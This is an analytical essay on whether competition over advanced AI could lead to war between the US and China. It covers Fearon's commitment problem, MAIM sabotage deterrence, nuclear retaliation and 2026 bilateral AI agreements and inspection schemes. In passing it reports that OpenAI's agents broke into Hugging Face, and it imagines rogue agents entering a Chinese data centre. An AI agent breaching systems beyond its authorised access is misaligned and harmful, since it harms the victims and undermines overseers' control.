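War harms both sides, so two governments that can roughly foresee the result of such an attack should both prefer to agree on something close to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments may fail to agree.

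### The commitment problem

Secrecy is one reason the race could lead to war. Governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they often gain by hiding it. Before the war of 1904–05, Japanese intelligence had learned much about the weaknesses of Russia's forces in Northeast Asia. Japan couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win, so Russia's leaders kept believing that Japan wouldn't dare to attack, and refused to compromise. A government with a secret AI breakthrough would have a similar problem, since a convincing demonstration might help its rival copy the breakthrough.

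The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side is mistaken. No court can force a powerful state to keep a promise. A rising state may sincerely promise moderation, but once stronger it will have good reason to demand more, and its rival knows this. The declining state may therefore attack because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it never expects an invasion.

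Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia would soon be much stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise never to threaten Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies both reasons to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more important. If the first state to build superintelligence could dictate to all the others, they would have little reason to trust any promise it made beforehand.

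### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over the rest of the world. The declining state's chance of winning a war is *p* now and *p′* later. A war would cost it *c* and would cost its rival *k*. The weight of the future is *d*, which leaves 1 − *d* for the present. The declining state fights if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p′* + *k*)

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of the best peace the declining state could get. It would have the whole prize now and would later get *p′* + *k*, the largest share its rival would give up to avoid a war.

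As an invented example, let *p* be 0.5, *p′* 0.05, *k* 0.1 and *d* 0.9. The best possible peace is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.235. If war costs the declining state 0.1, fighting is worth 0.40, so it attacks. If war costs it 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.20 and the condition fails.

That isn't enough to guarantee peace, because the formula assumes a very generous rival. In Fearon's own version, the rising state later offers only just enough to stop its rival from fighting. With these numbers that would be nothing, since the weaker state would pay more for a war than its 5% chance of winning is worth. The outcome then depends on the cost of war like this:

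| Cost of war to the declining state (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best possible peace | Value of a peace dictated later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.235 | 0.10 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.10 | Peace only if the declining state trusts its rival to be generous |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.10 | Peace |

How fast power shifts matters as much as the cost of war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 0.5 to 0.4, the best possible peace would be worth 0.55, more than fighting even if war cost nothing. With a war cost of 0.1, a dictated peace would be worth 0.37, only slightly less than the 0.40 from fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. An intelligence explosion might cause such a shift, but a contest in which Chinese developers stay a few months behind American ones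 would not.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons make *c*, the cost of war, enormous. If a war would destroy the declining state's cities, its cost to that state is probably greater than the value of the whole prize, so no future loss of power would justify starting one.

Governments have behaved roughly as this predicts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States has been more cautious with large rivals, even before they had the bomb. It didn't attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. It studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but let China test a bomb.

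Sabotage harms the attacker less than war does, unless it escalates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the losses from a nuclear war would be three times the value of the prize, and that sabotage has the same 50% chance of success as the war in the example. Sabotage is then a better option than the best possible peace if the chance of escalation is below about 9%. A government that would never start a war over AI might still order a cyberattack if it was confident the attack would stay limited.

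### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, bases a theory of deterrence on this kind of limited attack. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so should not try.

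The rivals have reason to act because the project's owner might dominate them if the project succeeds, and an owner who loses control of the system could bring about their destruction along with its own.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe steps of increasing severity:

1. Spies watch the rival's project.
2. Agents or hackers secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks damage its data centres or the power plants that supply them.
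4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect the milder steps to be enough in most cases.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore doesn't require weapons that could survive a first strike.

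They think states are already close to this situation, whether or not anyone wants it. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. On this view, states can only choose whether sabotage happens under some shared rules. The rules would include a known order of escalation, talks about what would trigger each step, and inspections.

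The evidence from 2026 gives more support to the claim that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage than to the claim that this vulnerability deters anyone. The NSA's reported use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks would fit the first step toward sabotage. Deterrence works only if fear makes somebody hold back, and the leading companies' spending on computing shows no sign of that. Perhaps no project is close enough to superintelligence yet for the threat to matter.

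### Whether a rival's progress can be seen

To deter a rival, a government has to be able to observe what the rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold writes that a government might miss the advance that lets its rival dominate, or might mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it.

Satellites can detect large data centres but not better training methods. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in Washington even though the company published its work, and models that a company uses only internally are even harder to assess.

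Even if false alarms are rare in any one year, they can become likely over a decade. If each of two governments had a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other was about to win, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 64%.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are largely right, since a frightened government might attack because of bad intelligence even without a theory of deterrence. But governments following MAIM would prepare sabotage and regard it as legitimate, so a false alarm could lead to an attack more quickly.

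Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections to improve visibility, and they advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This conflicts with the usual advice to tighten security against theft. A company that keeps Chinese spies out protects its model weights, but it also makes Beijing less certain about what it is building, which could make an attack more likely if there are no inspections. Inspectors might be able to ease this tension by confirming the size of a training run without seeing the weights.

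### Where the line lies

Rivals also need some shared idea of what would trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks the clear line that helps nuclear deterrence work, because AI improves gradually, while a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, leaving too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier line if one proved necessary.

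According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), rivals must be able to monitor progress towards any such line, and stopping a project there must still prevent smarter-than-human AI. An early line is safer but harder to justify, because it would forbid work that companies already do. A company like Anthropic can hand over its research to AI task by task, so there may be no day when the research obviously becomes autonomous.

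A red line can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no rival seems eager to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because states can easily avoid a line they have little to gain from approaching, such as blacking out an American city, while an AI company and its government gain from every step towards a red line on AI.

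### Whether sabotage would work

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of their objections is that a state loses its AI programme whether it is sabotaged or gives in to the threat, so it might as well keep racing and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. Protecting a project against sabotage would divert money and effort from research. Rivals could also threaten worse sabotage against the riskiest methods, giving the state a reason to choose safer ones. And if the state ignored each warning, everyone would know its intentions. This answers part of the objection, but it makes MAIM a way to slow a determined rival rather than the assured malfunction its name describes.

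Mazarr later argued in RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. China would find it difficult to bomb data centres in Texas. A cyberattack could reach them, but the owners could restore their software from backups. Physical damage to the power supply would last longer, since a large transformer can take more than two years to replace.

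Sabotage is harder when chips and model weights are spread out. Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so an American campaign against Chinese AI might have to attack data centers in countries friendly to the United States. The owner of a trained model can also keep copies of its weights in many places. Saboteurs therefore have to act before training ends, or destroy enough computing power that nobody can run the copies on a large scale.

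A government could also make up for much of the damage by nationalizing what was left, so sabotage meant to prevent a national AI project might lead the government to start one. Based on Berg and Ho's estimate of what pooling would add, if an attack destroyed 80% of America's AI chips and the government pooled the rest, the leading project could have roughly as much computing power as before.

Past attempts to stop nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage usually delays them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Iraq began a larger and more secret weapons programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise calls it implausible that deterrence could stop AI for good, though it could hold back the most advanced systems for a while. Whether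 a delay is worth the risk depends on how governments use the extra time.

### Whether sabotage would escalate

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry that a government with poor intelligence would strike too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say the bid for total dominance is the aggression and sabotage is self-defence. International opinion might eventually agree with Hendrycks and Khoja, but that would be little help in a crisis if the government under attack disagreed.

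An attack on an AI project could look like the start of a wider war, because the same data centres may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. The government under attack might also blame the wrong country. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out, so MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, but retaliation does. OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If rogue agents got into a Chinese data centre during a crisis, Beijing might not believe that it was an accident.

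*Against racing to AGI* argues that better defences against hackers and saboteurs could make the situation worse. If hacking and sabotage stopped working, a government could threaten its rival only with missiles. It would then have to choose between accepting the rival's superintelligence and starting a war.

The losing side could also respond by going faster. A Lowy Institute article argues that if the first state to build AGI wins everything, each will want to launch before the other, even if its system is unsafe. Threats of sabotage could add to that pressure, since a project that expects an attack has a reason to finish before it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that sabotage with warnings is still safer than what they see as the alternative, an opaque race between heavily protected projects. They also think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright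 war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

### How likely RAND thinks a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the most complete study of the subject, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judged the danger real but its probability low in absolute terms.

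A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considers what could make a preventive attack more likely. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that the risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring both explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead.

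A leader might hold one of these beliefs without the others, but somebody who expects an intelligence explosion will probably hold all four. If the beliefs were independent, and each had a 50% chance of being widespread among a country's leaders, the chance of all four being widespread would be about 6%. Because they are linked, the chance of an attack could rise suddenly if one dramatic event changed leaders' minds about AI in general. Leaders would still have to think that an attack would work and that they could bear the consequences.

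Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The usual scenario is the reverse, with China attacking a United States that is ahead. One plausible reason for their finding is that a state with AGI might expect to win easily, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger enemy. It is reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly on the atomic bomb, though it then had few bombs and no easy way to destroy the Soviet programme.

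Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes that informing leaders about powerful AI might help them prepare for it, but could also give them the beliefs that make an attack more likely. Uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure, according to a RAND abstract that an Argentine site reposted under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

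Other RAND researchers would rather make losing the race less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. This is nearly the opposite of leaving projects open to sabotage. The worked example supports their approach. A declining state whose cost of war is 0.1 won't attack once better defences have cut its chance of success from 50% to 15%, even if it expects its rival to dictate the later peace. With a 50% chance of success, it still won't attack if it expects to keep a 45% chance of winning later, instead of 5%.

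### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

The most extreme fears about losing the race are based on the assumption that superintelligence could take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. They expect the main advantage to come from inventing and deploying new weapons faster than anyone else, so their argument doesn't depend on a particular invention.

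Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. They considered whether AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, disable the systems that command them, or shoot down the missiles that survived. They concluded that each method faces serious physical and practical obstacles and that the defender can respond. Fearon takes a similar view in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

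Submarines could remain hard to find even with advanced AI. Seawater blocks radio waves and most light within a short distance, so the best way to find a submarine is to listen for it, and a modern one can be nearly as quiet as the sea around it. AI can pick out a faint sound that people would miss, but only if a sensor was close enough to record it, and the oceans are vast. On land, a country can make its launchers harder to find by building decoys and moving the launchers more often.

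An attacker would also need almost perfect results. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, according to outside estimates. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be roughly 1 in 400. Missile defence would help, but if a first strike destroyed 95% of the warheads and defences stopped 90% of the rest, three would still get through. These chances aren't independent, because several warheads share a submarine or a storage site, but one missed submarine could still destroy several cities.

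A cyberattack on command systems could disable many missiles at once through a single flaw, but nuclear powers keep these systems off public networks and have backups. Isolation isn't complete protection, since Stuxnet got into a plant that had no internet connection, but that operation could fail without disaster for the attackers. Nobody can fully rehearse disarming a nuclear power, and a president would have to risk several cities on an AI's assurance that the attack would work.

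These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will defeat nuclear retaliation soon. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do it after years of inventing new sensors and weapons, since nobody knows what it would find. An advantage that left nuclear retaliation possible might not be worth much. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still couldn't impose its will on them.

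A government may react before it is certain that its deterrent will fail. If Beijing feared that AI could find its submarines, it could build more warheads, prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. Each of these steps would make a disarming strike harder, but would also raise the risk of a false alarm starting a nuclear war.

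## What agreements between Washington and Beijing can restrain

A misunderstanding could start a war over AI in several ways, for example if one country mistakes a malfunction for an attack. The US and Chinese governments have agreed more about this danger than about any other. They have promised to warn each other of AI incidents and have said that humans should keep control of some military decisions, but they have not agreed to any limits on what either country may build.

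### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Six months later, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written summaries of the meeting included this in almost the same words. The talks begun in Geneva did not continue after the administration changed in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had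 gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first session of a new AI dialogue. Xi then visited Washington, and each government published a list of results, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of any kind. The Chinese list describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it respected the American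 term.

VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Bessent had proposed the channel amid worries about cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. These worries suggest the channel's purpose, but not when officials should use it.

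The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. Bessent expected it to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the session took place on time.

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ on AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that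 it "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's statement, and the Chinese account presents it as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed some minimum limits on AI would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). By 28 November, neither government had explained how their understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

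| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Matching written summaries |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on SI and a channel for SI incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Matching written texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A human takes part in any major military operation | AI should always remain under human control | Bessent's spoken account, and a written summary of Xi's remarks |

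Washington and Beijing can agree on a text when they want to. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". All three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The understanding on military AI has no comparable text.

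### Communication: whether anyone answers

Agreements between Washington and Beijing cover how the two governments communicate and how their armed forces use AI. An agreement could also limit how developers build AI, which would restrain the race most but would be the hardest to verify.

An agreement to keep a communication channel open is the easiest kind to check, because either side can call and see whether anyone answers. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and test it every hour. But a working line doesn't help if one side won't talk. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

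It is harder to check whether a government reports everything it should, and the government itself may not know of an incident. OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had that week to draw its own conclusions about the attack. A developer could meet California's 15-day reporting deadline and still tell officials too late for a useful warning. A channel between governments will work much better if companies in both countries have to report quickly.

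A government might also hide an accident in a secret military project. But a Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that a rival could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The channel is best suited to that case, because a government has a strong reason to report the malfunction if silence could lead to retaliation.

### Use: whether a human really decides

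A promise to keep humans involved is harder to check because compliance depends on software settings and secret procedures. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack on its own. A foreign observer could watch it wait during an exercise and still not know what it would do in a war. Even a human who approves every attack may have little control, since an officer with ten seconds to approve 40 targets can't examine them. Records of who approved each attack might later show whether the promise was kept, but armed forces are unlikely to give them to an enemy.

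Bessent's wording adds to the difficulty. In the same interview, The Straits Times reports, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks out a single truck, while the second, narrower one might let a general launch 1,000 drones that choose their own targets, because a human ordered the operation. The Pentagon could keep the narrower promise and still buy most of the autonomous weapons in its budget request.

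The Lima statement covers much less, but its meaning is clearer. Launching a nuclear weapon is a distinct decision, and few leaders would want to leave it to a machine, so both governments will probably keep the promise even though neither can inspect the other's launch procedures. But the statement doesn't cover the advice a leader receives. If a president launched because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, the promise would not be broken, because a human would still have made the decision.

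### Development: chips, data centres and inspectors

No agreement limits AI development in either country. An agreement that did might cap the computing power a developer uses to train one model, because computing power is easier to measure than what the model can do.

Suppose the cap were 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. At 40% of its capacity, an Nvidia H100 does about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 6.8 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A developer would need about 146,000 of these chips to reach the cap in that time, and together they would draw roughly 200 megawatts, including cooling. It would be hard to hide that many chips and that much electricity use.

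Inspectors looking for violations could start at the factories, because very few companies can make the best chips. They could record how many chips each factory produces, number every chip and later visit a random sample to confirm that the chips are where their owners say. Chips could also transmit their location. Inspectors could then search satellite images for large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that don't belong to a declared data centre.

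But satellites can't show what a data centre is doing. To make this possible to check, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of how the model was trained, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. They could do this inside a sealed facility so that the weights never left. The method is promising in theory, but no two rival states have used it.

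Several kinds of cheating would remain difficult to detect:

- A patient developer could spread the same training run over a year and use only about 40,000 chips.
- Better methods could reduce the number further. If they made training three times as efficient each year, about 16,000 chips could produce an equally good model in 100 days after two years, with a little over 20 megawatts. The cap would have to fall as methods improved.
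- Developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt tasks and learn from the results, which can look much like ordinary use by customers.
- A register would miss chips that smugglers moved before it began, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model.

Inspections would also require access that both governments have reason to refuse. Chinese officials might suspect American inspectors of spying, and Americans already worry about Chinese spies in AI companies. In July 2025, after American politicians proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained back doors. The two countries would probably need to design and test the inspection equipment together, so that each could be confident it did only what it was supposed to do.

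### What made nuclear arms control possible

The nuclear agreements of the Cold War followed roughly the same order, from communication to limits that required inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. In August they agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Washington wanted about seven a year, and Moscow offered only two or three. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. They began stationing inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories only after the treaty of 1987, 25 years after the crisis.

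Some of the conditions that made those agreements possible also exist for AI. Both governments fear accidents and misuse by others, and their leaders met three times in 2026. Advanced chips come from few factories, and the largest data centres are easy to see from space. But no AI incident has frightened leaders as the Cuban missile crisis did.

The United States and China also lack rough equality in AI. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to put nuclear technology under international control and to give up its own weapons once the controls were in place. Moscow rejected the plan and kept working on its own bomb. By 1972 the two sides were much closer in nuclear strength, and a limit no longer meant accepting permanent inferiority. China rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller, according to The Korea Times' *Trump,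 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China is also short of advanced chips, so it could object to a cap on AI computing on the same grounds. Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't share its advances because it was so far ahead.

An agreement is also easier to accept when a small violation does little harm. In the 1980s, each superpower had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so another 50 hidden away would hardly have changed the balance. An illegal AI project could be much more dangerous if it set off an intelligence explosion. People who expect such an explosion therefore have the most reason to want limits but also need the strictest inspections. If AI advances gradually, inspectors have more time to catch cheats, and governments can tolerate less reliable inspections.

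Arms control also took time, with the talks that led to the 1972 agreement lasting about 30 months. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, have recently doubled every four months. At that pace, they would grow about 180-fold in 30 months. Even if the true pace is much slower, negotiators would have to write rules for systems that don't exist yet.

Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said it is very hard for someone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to offer to give up half, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. If Washington and Beijing can't agree to count warheads, they are unlikely to agree soon on something as difficult as AI training.

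### Two readings of 2026

The talks look worthwhile to people who think rivals can compete and still manage the dangers. Washington and Moscow did so in May 1972, when they signed their missile agreement less than three weeks after President Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it created because these could stop disputes from escalating. The summit also sped up work on military crisis communications.

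On a more sceptical reading, the talks restrain nothing. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rules on rented computing power, which two Chinese ministries opposed. Beijing dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Trump wants faster development. At the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, or anything else that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's translation. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI but is also willing to talk to Washington directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*. For now, any limits would have to come from the two-way talks.

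These agreements don't require any developer in either country to change its plans. But an incident channel can be useful without slowing the race, just as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow reduced the danger of war without removing any missiles. The talks on testing could eventually do more, because the two governments can't limit dangerous AI abilities until they agree on how to measure them.

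The main weakness of the optimistic reading is that the AI dialogue depends on trade relations. Bessent and He meet often, which helps, but mostly to discuss tariffs and farm goods. A new trade dispute could interrupt the talks on AI, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Chip controls could also make limits on AI development harder to check. If the controls push China to make its own advanced chips, only Beijing will know how many exist.

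Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Without slowing either country down, they could make the existing agreements more useful by defining what counts as an AI incident and publishing the understanding on military AI in matching English and Chinese texts.
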